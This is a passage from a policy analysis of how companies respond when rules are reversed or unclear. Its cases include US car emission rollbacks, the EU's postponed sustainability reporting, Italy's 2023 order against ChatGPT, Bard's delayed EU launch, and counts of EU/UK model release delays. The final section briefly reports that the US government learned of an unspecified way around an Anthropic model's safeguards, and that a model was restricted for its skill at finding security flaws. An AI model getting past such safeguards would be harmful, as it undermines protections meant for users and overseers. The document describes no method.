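For a foreign developer, the amendment would partly soften the rules and partly clarify them. A company that already trains on Europeans' data under legitimate interests would change nothing and face less risk of a fine. A company that has left the data out could add it to its next training run without writing off much past spending. The amendment would also affect users outside the EU. A developer usually trains one model for all its markets, so whatever European law keeps out of the training data is missing for users in Brazil and Japan as well. This makes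 training harder to split by region than a privacy policy, which can be adapted with one clause.

The GDPR has already delayed some AI launches in Europe, so developers have a reason to want the amendment. But they have little reason to wait for it, because Parliament may change the text, and Schrems and others could challenge the final version in court, as they did with the transfer frameworks. A developer that trains on Europeans' data in the meantime is subject to the GDPR as the EU adopted it in 2016 and as regulators now interpret it.

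## Two reversals outside technology: US car emission limits and EU sustainability reporting

No legislature has yet reversed the central rules of the GDPR, so there is no evidence from the GDPR of what firms do when a strict rule they already meet is removed. Carmakers in the United States have faced such a reversal twice since 2018, with a new government restoring the rule in between. The EU made a reversal in 2025, when it postponed sustainability reports that tens of thousands of companies were due to publish.

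### California's limits and the single national fleet

Federal law bars American states other than California from setting their own emission limits for new cars. California regulated car pollution before the federal government did, so the Clean Air Act lets it set stricter limits if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Other states may then copy California's limits, and fourteen had done so by June 2020.

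The greenhouse-gas limits apply to the average across all the cars a company sells in a model year, not to each car. A carmaker could therefore meet a California-only limit without designing new cars, by sending more of its efficient models there and selling more pickup trucks in Texas. Carmakers have nevertheless preferred a common limit. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Looking Forward from California's Historic Agreement with Automakers* describes the wish to sell "a single national fleet" as central to the industry's approach for decades. That wish helped produce agreements with California and the Obama administration in 2009 and 2012, and the 2012 agreement tightened the standards by about 5% a year until 2025.

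Donald Trump's first administration set out to loosen those limits, partly at the industry's request. Carmakers asked for easier rules within days of the November 2016 election, according to the *CARB Waiver Timeline* by the California Air Resources Board, the state's vehicle-emissions regulator. In August 2018 the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel-economy standards, proposed to freeze the limits at their 2020 level until 2026 and to withdraw California's permission to set its own. This went further than many carmakers wanted, because California was certain to sue and might win. In June 2019 seventeen companies, including Ford, General Motors (GM), Toyota and Volvo, asked the federal and California governments to agree on a compromise, but the White House refused.

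### Two camps that wanted the same thing

On 25 July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW made their own compromise with California, described in the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. Greenhouse-gas limits would tighten by 3.7% a year for five years, instead of the 4.7% a year for four years required by the existing rule. After compounding, the total cuts are almost the same, at 17.2% under the agreement and 17.5% under the existing rule. The final federal rollback, published in April 2020, required 1.5% a year, or 7.3% over five years.

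The four companies promised to meet the agreed limits throughout the United States, not just in California. They accounted for about 30% of US vehicle sales, and three of them were foreign.

The carmakers said in a joint statement that the deal gave them "much-needed regulatory certainty" and let them satisfy state and federal rules with one fleet. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, and a long lawsuit between Washington and California would have left them unsure what they could sell in the mid-2020s. CalMatters (2020) reported that California also gave them an extra year and more flexibility, in place of the stricter rules that could apply if the state won in court. The companies gave up the full benefit of the federal rollback, and in return they no longer risked having to meet California's original schedule.

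GM, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and ten smaller carmakers took the other side in October 2019, according to Associated Press' *Automakers side with Trump in legal fight with California* (2019). They joined a lawsuit in support of the federal government's position that California had no right to set its own limits. Their stated reason was the "certainty of one national program", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Automakers swerve, side with Trump against California lawsuit*. Both groups of carmakers asked for certainty and a single standard, but they disagreed about which government could provide them.

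The outcome depended heavily on the next election. Autoblog (2019) pointed out that the companies backing Trump risked a Democrat winning in 2020 and reversing the rollback. The signatories publicly argued for certainty, and we can only infer that they also expected a later government to restore the rule. GM's conduct makes that inference more plausible for the industry as a whole. It withdrew from the lawsuit on 23 November 2020, three weeks after Joe Biden's election, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, wrote that she was excited to work with the new president on a national standard.

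Trump mocked the signatories as "Foolish executives!", and in September 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four automakers. They still signed final contracts in August 2020, joined by Volvo, and these ran through model year 2026, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*.

It is harder to tell how much cleaner the agreement made their cars. The Biden administration tightened the federal limits by nearly 10% for model year 2023 alone, so the agreement demanded much more than federal law mainly in model year 2022. Engineers had designed most of that year's cars before the federal government finished its rollback. The agreement shows what the companies were willing to promise, but measuring its effect would require comparing their cars' emissions with those of carmakers that did not sign.

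### What the same firms did after 2025

Biden's EPA restored California's waiver in March 2022. In December 2024 it approved a much more ambitious state rule, Advanced Clean Cars II, which would require all new cars to be zero-emission by 2035. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling this approval and two others for trucks. Congress also abolished the penalties for missing federal fuel-economy standards.

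In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026) states that all the agency's greenhouse-gas rules for new vehicles rested on that finding, and the agency eliminated them all. NHTSA completed the rollback in September with *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which changes the fuel-economy standards for model years 2022 to 2031. In its proposal for the rule, NHTSA projected an average of 34.5 miles per gallon in 2031, compared with about 50.4 under the Biden rule.

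Four reports cover the carmakers' responses. The California Governor's Office announced in *ICYMI* (2022) that the five signatories had gone to court to defend California's waiver. In August 2025, Reynolds (2025) relayed the companies' answers to the trade paper Automotive News, which had asked whether they still followed their agreements, in *Six Automakers Still Bound By California Emission Laws*. CBT News's *GM pushes back against California's ban on gas-powered vehicles* covers GM's lobbying, and the Associated Press's *Trump admin lowers fuel economy standards. Detroit automakers welcome change* (2026) covers reactions to the latest cuts.

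| Company | During the 2018–2020 rollback | While the rules were being restored | Since the 2025 repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Signed with California | Defended California's waiver in court | Gave Automotive News no answer about its agreement; welcomed lower fuel-economy standards |
| Honda, Volkswagen, BMW | Signed with California | Defended the waiver in court | Gave Automotive News no answer about their agreements |
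| Volvo Cars | Signed with California in 2020 | Defended the waiver in court | Said it still complied and had not changed its product plans |
| Fiat Chrysler, now Stellantis | Joined the federal side | Signed with California in 2024 | Said it still honoured its agreement; welcomed lower fuel-economy standards |
| GM | Joined the federal side | Left the lawsuit | Urged employees to lobby against California's electric-car rule; welcomed lower fuel-economy standards |

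GM has changed its position each time the White House has changed party. The signatories supported the limits they had accepted more consistently, but they did not give the same support to California's next rule. Ford and Volkswagen belong to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the trade group that wrote to House members in 2025 in support of cancelling the rule's approval. The group warned that carmakers might soon have to send fewer petrol cars to the states with the rule, CBT News reported. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) said it objected to "the mandate – not the technology". Much of the industry kept meeting the old limits, which its cars already satisfied, while fighting a new one that would require different cars.

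Reynolds cites analysts who expected that keeping the agreements would cost little by then, because the vehicles were already deep into their product cycles and companies could close any gap by selling more hybrids and efficient models. State officials also considered the agreements enforceable contracts, and for most signatories they had only about a year left. Stellantis made a larger commitment, with electric-vehicle sales targets through model year 2030, but it may ask for changes if the targets put it at a disadvantage against competitors.

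California's rules have not disappeared completely either. The state fell back on its older limits for smog-forming pollution and greenhouse gases and holds them at their 2025 level, with no quota for electric cars. Carmakers already meet these limits, according to *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)* (Reichmuth, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports them. In June 2026 the EPA tried to open the way for Congress to cancel the waivers behind these limits too, and in September a court issued a preliminary injunction in California's favour (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*, 2026). Carmakers that have stayed at 2025 levels in California may therefore simply be obeying the law there.

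Carmakers changed their investment in future products much faster than the cars they had on sale. Lee (2026), in *Trump made it easier to build gas guzzlers. Will Detroit bite?*, reports that Ford wrote off $19.5 billion that it had put into electric-vehicle factories and battery plants, and that GM and Stellantis announced similar losses. Congress had also ended the tax breaks for buyers of electric cars, so the write-offs do not show the effect of the emission limits alone. Ford is still developing a new electric platform, due in 2027, which its chief executive, Jim Farley, described as a hedge in case regulation returns. This is the clearest statement by any of these companies that it is planning for that possibility. According to Healy, in *Regulatory Rollbacks Complicate Car Co. Compliance Plans*, the whole industry must decide whether the rollback is lasting or temporary.

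### The truck makers that left their agreement

Heavy-truck makers made a similar promise and abandoned it. In July 2023 Daimler Truck, International, Paccar and Volvo Group, which is a separate company from Volvo Cars, signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California. These four companies control about 99% of the American heavy-truck market. They promised to meet the state's truck rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over its authority, and in exchange California relaxed some limits and gave them more time. On paper this was a stronger commitment than the carmakers had made, because it covered the event that followed.

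On 11 August 2025, two months after Trump signed the resolutions, all four truck makers sued to end the Clean Truck Partnership. Trucks, Parts, Service's *Class 8 truck makers suing CARB; seek to dissolve Clean Truck Partnership* (2025) reports that they wanted certainty for "meaningful product planning". The carmakers had said almost the same thing when they signed their agreement in 2019. In October, a federal court temporarily barred California from enforcing the partnership.

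Besides the repeal, the companies faced an FTC investigation into whether the partnership broke antitrust law. The FTC closed the case a day after the lawsuit began. Its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) lists the companies' written promises, including that they would ignore the agreement's restrictions and never again sign a similar clause with a state. The antitrust case was easier to bring because competitors had signed one joint document, whereas each carmaker had a separate contract.

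Cost may explain more of the difference. The FTC cites trucking-industry testimony from 2023 that a battery-electric truck cost two to three times as much as a diesel one. The carmakers could satisfy their agreements by adjusting which models they sold, but the truck makers had to sell trucks that many customers did not want at that price. Because the investigation was running at the same time, nobody can tell from this case alone whether the truck makers would have kept their promise after the repeal without federal pressure.

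### The EU's postponed sustainability reports

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to publish audited information about their effects on the climate, nature and workers, and about how these issues affect their finances. The Commission expected it to cover about 50,000 companies. The largest listed companies published their first reports in 2025, covering 2024. Other large companies, including large European subsidiaries of American and Asian groups, were to follow in 2026, and smaller listed ones in 2027. Non-EU parent companies with more than €150 million of turnover in the EU had until 2029.

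In April 2025 the EU adopted a "stop-the-clock" directive that delayed the 2026 and 2027 start dates for sustainability reporting by two years but kept the 2029 date for non-EU parent companies. In February 2026 it limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, and raised the threshold for non-EU parents to €450 million of EU turnover. Most of the postponed companies learned within a year that they would never have to report, so those that had stopped preparing in April 2025 saved money.

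The postponement came after companies had already sunk part of the cost. A company due to report on 2025 needed to collect data from January of that year, so by April it had usually chosen its topics, bought software and trained staff. It could still save the yearly cost of collecting the data, writing the report and paying an auditor. If the sunk-cost reasoning is right, such companies would keep their data systems and drop the audit, or replace the full report with a shorter one.

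Surveys suggest that many companies intended to carry on. In 2024 Workiva, which sells reporting software, surveyed more than 2,000 people who work on such reports. About four in five of those whose companies the directive did not cover said they planned to follow it at least in part, which on its face is a large de facto Brussels effect. In early 2025 Workiva found that 85% of companies meant to continue with their climate disclosure plans despite political changes. Both surveys preceded the stop-the-clock directive, and in both a firm that profits from reporting questioned people whose jobs depend on it. Respondents also did not have to commit their companies to the yearly expense of an audited report. The figures are better read as an upper limit on how many companies would continue without a legal duty.

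Published reports are better evidence, but those from 2025 come mainly from companies whose reporting deadlines the EU did not postpone. EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's reporting standards, examined 656 of them. Germany is closer to a test because it had failed to write the directive into national law by the end of 2024, so its companies had no legal duty to use the new European standards in their first reports. Most of the 40 companies in the DAX, the leading German share index, still applied those standards wholly or partly. But they had prepared for years and still had to publish a non-financial statement under an older law, and most expected Germany to adopt the directive soon. Their reports show that firms will finish work that is nearly done, but not that they would repeat it every year after a repeal.

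For companies whose reporting was postponed, the key figure is how many of those originally due to report in 2026 published an audited report that year anyway. That count could mislead for non-EU groups, because a 2023 California law requires large companies that do business in the state to disclose their emissions. An American group that kept its data systems may have done so to comply with that law rather than the EU rules.

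### What carries over to AI developers

Sunk costs are the most direct parallel between these cases and AI developers. A developer that has written its risk-management procedures and technical documents for the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules is in much the same position as a company that had bought its sustainability-reporting software by April 2025.

Customers can also keep a requirement in place after legislators drop it. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system may keep asking for test results and documentation because it has its own risks to manage. But the reporting case suggests that such demand comes partly from the law, so some buyers will stop asking once the law no longer requires them to. Large companies asked their suppliers for sustainability data because they had to report on their supply chains, and the 2026 changes gave companies with up to 1,000 employees the right to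 refuse requests that go beyond a simpler voluntary standard.

Software developers have much less reason than carmakers to prepare for the return of a repealed rule. A car design stays on sale for years, so Ford had to guess in 2019 what the law would require in 2026. An AI developer replaces its main models within months and can switch off a feature or add a notice in one region in days. It can therefore quickly take advantage of a repeal and comply again if the rule comes back, except where the rule concerns training data.

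Carmakers also wanted to build one fleet for the whole country, so they accepted limits stricter than federal law in every state. An AI developer whose compliance consists of settings and documents has much less to gain from uniformity.

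## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT and the late launch of Google Bard

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and did not say when the order would end. In April 2023 OpenAI changed a few of ChatGPT's settings and documents, and had to decide whether each change would apply in Italy, across Europe or worldwide. A few weeks later Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in most of the world but kept it out of the EU until July.

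The GDPR did not change during either episode. In Italy, the change was in a single authority's order, made when no regulator had yet settled what the GDPR requires of a company that trains a language model on text from the internet.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also reveal subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI counted 440 Italians among those potentially affected. The Garante opened an inquiry, and on 30 March its president signed an emergency order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or ban data processing.

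The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which later closed the inquiry, sets out the concerns behind the order. OpenAI had not properly informed users, or the other people whose data it had collected, and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

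The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report back, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the time.

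OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April and soon afterwards asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the authority replied with nine conditions, listed in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April. These covered a public explanation of how it trained its models, tools for objecting to the use of personal data, a new legal basis for training and a question about users' age. The other two required an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and an age-verification system in operation by 30 September.

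ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 17 days after OpenAI learned the conditions. The Garante had only suspended its March order, and it reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary.

### Worldwide, European or Italian

The conditions required OpenAI to make three of the tools available "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so the company could choose whether to offer them elsewhere.

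| Change | Where OpenAI applied it |
|---|---|
| Setting that turns off chat history and keeps those conversations out of training | Worldwide |
| Public page on how OpenAI trains its models; longer privacy policy | One text for all readers, with some rights only in certain jurisdictions |
| Form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, or asking for its deletion | Europe |
| Pop-up asking returning users to confirm their age | Italy |
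| Age checks by an outside company, Yoti | Italy |
| Information campaign in newspapers and other media | Italy |

The setting is the best candidate for a de facto Brussels effect. OpenAI released it on 25 April, three days before ChatGPT's return, and *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* describes it as "rolling out to all users". But Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, denied that it came from the Italian ban and credited months of work on user control, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI told the Garante that users could already opt out of training by contacting customer support when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and through an online form from February 2023, which partly supports her. The order therefore did not create the choice, though it may have brought the setting forward by some weeks.

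OpenAI's public explanation of training followed the pattern of Pinterest's 2018 privacy policy. Anyone could read it, but Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023), a British law firm's review of the changes, noted that OpenAI told people they could object "in certain jurisdictions". OpenAI also changed the legal basis for training in its privacy policy from the user's contract to legitimate interests, which meant little to an American user.

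OpenAI offered the objection form more widely than the Garante had asked. Chan (2023), in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, describes it as a form for EU users, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied its answers across Europe. The company had a practical reason to do so, because France and Spain had begun their own inquiries and the European Data Protection Board had set up a task force on ChatGPT. All these regulators enforce the same law, so a form that satisfied the Garante might head off similar orders elsewhere.

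The age pop-up appeared to people with an Italian internet address and asked them to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent (The Next Web, *ChatGPT is back in Italy*, 2023). Yoti's more demanding checks came later in the year. A user could take a selfie from which software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a temporary payment of 30 pence on a credit card. Yoti then told OpenAI only whether the person had passed. OpenAI told the Garante that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required such checks and that it had accepted them voluntarily, so it had no legal reason to repeat them in France or Texas.

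### Why the costs sorted the changes this way

The redesign in the earlier worked example costs almost nothing if it is a menu setting that engineers have already written for one country. Limiting the setting to that country means checking each user's location and maintaining two menus. If that costs more in a single year than the redesign, the break-even chance of repeal is above 100%, and the worldwide version is cheaper however soon the order might end. OpenAI gave up some training data from users who switched the setting on, but most of them could already have opted out.

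Age checks have the opposite cost structure, because the company pays for each person it checks. At a hypothetical price of 20 cents per check, checking 1.8 million Italians would cost €360,000, while checking 100 million people worldwide would cost €20 million. Some users would also leave when asked for a selfie or a passport. Using one version everywhere would not save enough to offset these costs, so a separate Italian version is cheaper even if the order is permanent.

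The objection form lies between the two, because publishing it takes little work but somebody has to handle each request, and some requests are hard to satisfy. OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected false statements about people where it could, for instance by training the model further, and otherwise stopped the model from giving out the information. Handling requests from countries whose law did not require it would have added work every year.

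On this reasoning, the order's uncertain length had little influence on where OpenAI applied its changes. Even under a permanent rule, OpenAI would have made the cheapest change worldwide and limited the most expensive one to Italy. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would estimate the ages of ChatGPT users generally, three weeks after the parents of a Californian teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. The lawsuit is a far more likely cause of that decision than the Italian order.

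All of these were late forks, in Siegmann and Anderljung's term. None required OpenAI to train a different model, and Italians got back the same one they had lost in March. The Garante asked for a way to correct false personal data, but it accepted deletion where correction was technically impossible. Lewis Silkin's lawyers pointed out that it was unclear whether a request would remove data the model had already learned from. If the authority had demanded a model trained without Italians' data, OpenAI would have had to choose between retraining for everybody, keeping a separate model for Italy and staying out of the country. The uncertain length of the order would have mattered much more in that case, because the cost of retraining cannot be recovered.

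### The fine and its annulment

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its worldwide turnover in 2023. Of the total, €9 million was for the lack of a documented legal basis, poor information and missing age checks between ChatGPT's launch and the March order. The Garante treated OpenAI's changes after the order as a mitigating factor. Another €320,000 was for failing to report the March data leak to the Garante. OpenAI had reported the leak to the Irish regulator instead, a day before founding its Irish subsidiary.

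The remaining €5.68 million of the fine was for OpenAI's handling of the information campaign. OpenAI had placed notices in two newspapers and arranged an interview with Murati without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which also considered the campaign too small. More than a third of the fine therefore concerned a condition that OpenAI could only have met in Italy. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

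OpenAI's defence shows how unclear the law's reach had been. The company argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, without planning a consumer service, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU discovered it and used it as one. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it processes personal data, whether or not its product succeeds.

No court has ruled on that dispute. In March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU answers to that country's regulator for data processing that affects several member states. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could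 act on its own. The Irish regulator became the lead authority on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its case for a fine.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it passed only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board to hold that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the change happens before a final decision. Legal scholars quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

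The annulment removed a penalty but not the law, which the Irish regulator can still apply to OpenAI. If OpenAI keeps the European form and the worldwide setting, that will therefore be little evidence of whether compliance survives a reversal. The judgment does give foreign developers more reason to open an office in a member state of their choice while an inquiry is still running elsewhere.

### Google waits for Dublin

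Google's European headquarters is in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission was its lead regulator from the start. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and expanded it to more than 180 countries and territories on 10 May, but not to the EU. In June the commission disclosed that Google had planned to launch in the EU that week. The commission had not received a detailed briefing or a data protection impact assessment, the document in which a company analyses the risks of its processing. Google postponed the launch, and Bard reached the EU on 13 July.

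The commission delayed Bard's EU launch by another month just by asking questions, without ever issuing an order, whereas the Garante had to act against a service that millions of Europeans were already using.

The commission said that Google had made its use of data more transparent, changed users' controls and agreed to report on Bard three months after the launch. The reporting obligation applied only in Europe, but anyone could read Google's explanations of its data use online, and controls such as choosing how long Google stores a conversation were ordinary account settings outside Europe too. The commission described the changes only in general terms, so it is impossible to tell which Google would have made anyway. OpenAI's changes are much easier to trace because it had to respond to a numbered list of public conditions.

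Translation may have been a reason for the wait. Bard worked only in English, Japanese and Korean in May and gained about 40 languages on the day it reached the EU. But Google had already opened it in many countries where few people speak any of those three, and had planned to enter the EU a month earlier. Canada, where the GDPR does not apply, had to wait until February 2024, and Google was then in a dispute with the Canadian government over payments to news publishers. Brazil got Bard on the same day as the EU. A late launch is therefore not proof of a privacy problem, though in the EU's case the regulator linked the last month of delay to its questions.

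### Why neither company waited for the rules to settle

Power plant owners who doubted a rule could delay buying a scrubber until a court decided. OpenAI could gain nothing by waiting, because the Garante would lift its order only once the company had met the conditions. Google was in a similar position, since the Irish commission could not finish examining documents it had not received. Both companies could shorten the uncertainty themselves at little expense. Their situation is closer to facing an unclear rule than one that legislators may repeal, because a firm facing a possible repeal can do little except lobby and wait.

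The effect on users outside Europe was small. They got a setting that OpenAI was probably already building, a fuller explanation of training and perhaps some of Google's controls. Within Europe, the Italian order had an effect beyond Italy through the objection tool. Fear of further orders explains this better than how long the first one lasted.

Both companies were American, wanted European users and were competing for the same new market in the same few months, so neither had much reason to stay out of Europe. By contrast, the Garante's January 2025 order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, involved companies that told the authority they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

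Bard's wait was also short compared with that of Meta's AI assistant, whose European launch was delayed by about nine months after the Irish commission questioned the company in 2024.

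## 375 model releases: how often the EU and UK waited, and why

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, has counted how often Europeans have to wait for a new model. Its June 2026 report, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. ChatGPT's suspension in Italy and Bard's late launch drew attention because they were unusual, so neither shows how common delays are.

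The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the US, later or never. When a release was late or missing, they searched public sources for the most likely cause. They call these attributions tentative, and a case they attributed to regulation may also have had other causes.

### What the count found

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
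| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the highest-ranked model of the time | One, of 71 days, in the web app only | None |

Of the 375 releases, 11% is about 41 and 7% is about 26. Together they nearly equal the 68 cases in the dataset, so the researchers apparently counted a model twice if it was late in both places. They named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, and something else in nine, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that was not ready. The other three cases fall into neither group.

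Roughly nine in ten releases therefore reached Europe at the same time as the United States, and the best models were almost never late. The researchers checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability. The one exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was unavailable to European users in the company's web app for 71 days in the spring of 2024. European developers could build applications with the same model through its API from the first day, so the trained model itself did not cause the delay. A company that runs a consumer service is directly responsible under the GDPR for what people type into it, while a business that builds on an API takes over much of that responsibility for its own users. That difference may explain the delay, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

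Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Images, audio and live video faced greater barriers than text, perhaps because faces and voices identify people more readily than most sentences do. For example, OpenAI's video generator Sora, which is not in the dataset, launched in December 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

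Measuring delay against the US release hides any Brussels effect. If a company postponed a model everywhere to satisfy the GDPR, the model would launch in all markets on the same day and count as on time. An on-time release also doesn't show how the company dealt with European law, because the dataset measures only withholding, one of a foreign developer's four choices.

### Nearly the same law, different regulators

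Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, so the four companies faced nearly the same text in both places. The researchers attribute the higher EU rate to more aggressive enforcement and to slower answers about how the law applies to training and running language models. The comparison isn't randomized, but it is the closest thing in AI to an experiment on the effects of unclear legal interpretation.

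*AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) attributes the delays to the number of authorities that interpret EU data protection law. Britain has one data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The EU has one in each of its 27 member states, Germany has 16 more at state level, and the law also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so there are potentially 46 different views. The European Data Protection Board is supposed to reconcile them, but companies told the European Commission that some national authorities do not follow its guidelines. Italy moved to ban DeepSeek, for example, while France and Spain only opened investigations.

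In the summer of 2024, EU and UK regulators both had to consider whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for training its models on users' public posts, a plan the company had paused. In September, after three months of talks with the ICO, Meta announced that it would go ahead in the UK. In the EU, the Irish regulator referred the question to the European Data Protection Board, whose December opinion still left Meta's case to national authorities. Arnal concludes that the GDPR's implementation, not the regulation itself, is holding back innovation.

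But the ICO never approved Meta's plan. It praised Meta's changes, such as a simpler way to object, and said it expected the company to show that it complied. Meta had learned that the regulator would probably not intervene, which is information about enforcement as much as about the meaning of the law. The Irish regulator, by contrast, accounted for 87% of all GDPR fines in the EU in 2023, according to the annual report that Arnal cites. In the first section's example, doubt about the cost of complying did not keep a firm out of a market, but a large fine for guessing wrong could have. The EU had both the doubt and the fines, so the comparison with Britain cannot show which had more effect.

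Language is another difference between the EU and the UK, since a company that is ready for American users is mostly ready for British ones. But language could not easily explain the whole gap of about 15 releases, because even if all twelve cases that the researchers did not attribute to regulation were in the EU, a gap of a few releases would probably remain. The gap also depends on Meta. If Meta had made a fifth of the 375 releases (a made-up share for illustration), the rates for the other three companies would be about 7% in the EU and 5% in the UK.

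The comparison provides little evidence about regulatory reversal, because the GDPR's main rules stayed in force in both the EU and the UK throughout. A company that held back a model was waiting for a regulator's answer or preparing its own documents, and the rules would still apply afterwards. The British version was, if anything, less secure, since governments proposed loosening it from 2021 onwards and Parliament passed a modest reform in June 2025. If the prospect of looser rules made developers wait, they should have waited longer in Britain, but they waited less. This is a weak test, because the British reforms offered little to companies that train language models.

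### Why the delays became rarer

Delays and non-releases became less common over the eight years. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

Five months is a short period, but the absence of EU delays is probably not luck. The dataset averages about four releases a month, or about 20 in five months. If each had an independent 11% chance of being late in the EU, there is about a 10% chance that all 20 would be on time. Companies probably release models more often now than in 2018, which would make luck even less likely. But delays are not independent, since one dispute with a regulator can hold up several models from the same company.

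The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that the companies changed from research organisations into businesses, with experienced compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. The other is that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to services built on language models, for example in the Board's opinion of December 2024. A July 2025 round-up by the law firm King & Spalding (2025) describes another example, a report on the privacy risks of language models that works through a customer service chatbot, an educational monitoring tool and a travel assistant.

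These explanations predict different patterns. If companies had simply matured, delays should have fallen at about the same time in both markets, including delays caused by missing languages or unfinished products. If clearer rules were the cause, delays should have fallen first in Britain, and mostly where training on personal data was the obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic had little to sell before 2022, but Google and Meta were large commercial companies with European lawyers long before 2018, so maturing is a poor explanation for Meta's high rate of delay.

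In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the GDPR for AI training, which gave companies some reason to wait for softer rules. None of the four held back a public model in the early months of 2026. This small test of regulatory reversal fits the prediction that developers will not stay out of a large market because its rules may change, but the proposal would do little for companies that already relied on legitimate interests.

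### Access that depends on Washington

The count of zero covers only models that anyone can use. In early 2026 the developers also released several models only to selected organisations, under "trusted-access" programmes. The researchers list GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because it is good at finding security flaws. They conclude that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

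The strongest evidence for this came after the dataset ends. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the restricted Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, which was on general sale, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws.

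Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. The order applied only to foreigners, but the company evidently could not separate them from its other customers in one evening. This is an example of what Bradford calls non-divisibility, in which a rule about one group of users changes the product for all of them because the company cannot split it. The rule usually comes from the EU, but here it came from the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the next such order by cutting off only foreigners.

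The Commerce Department soon withdrew the order, dropping the licence requirement on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to work on standards for later models. The model's quick return shows that a developer can easily restore access, but not that developers wait for reversals, because Anthropic had no choice about leaving the market.

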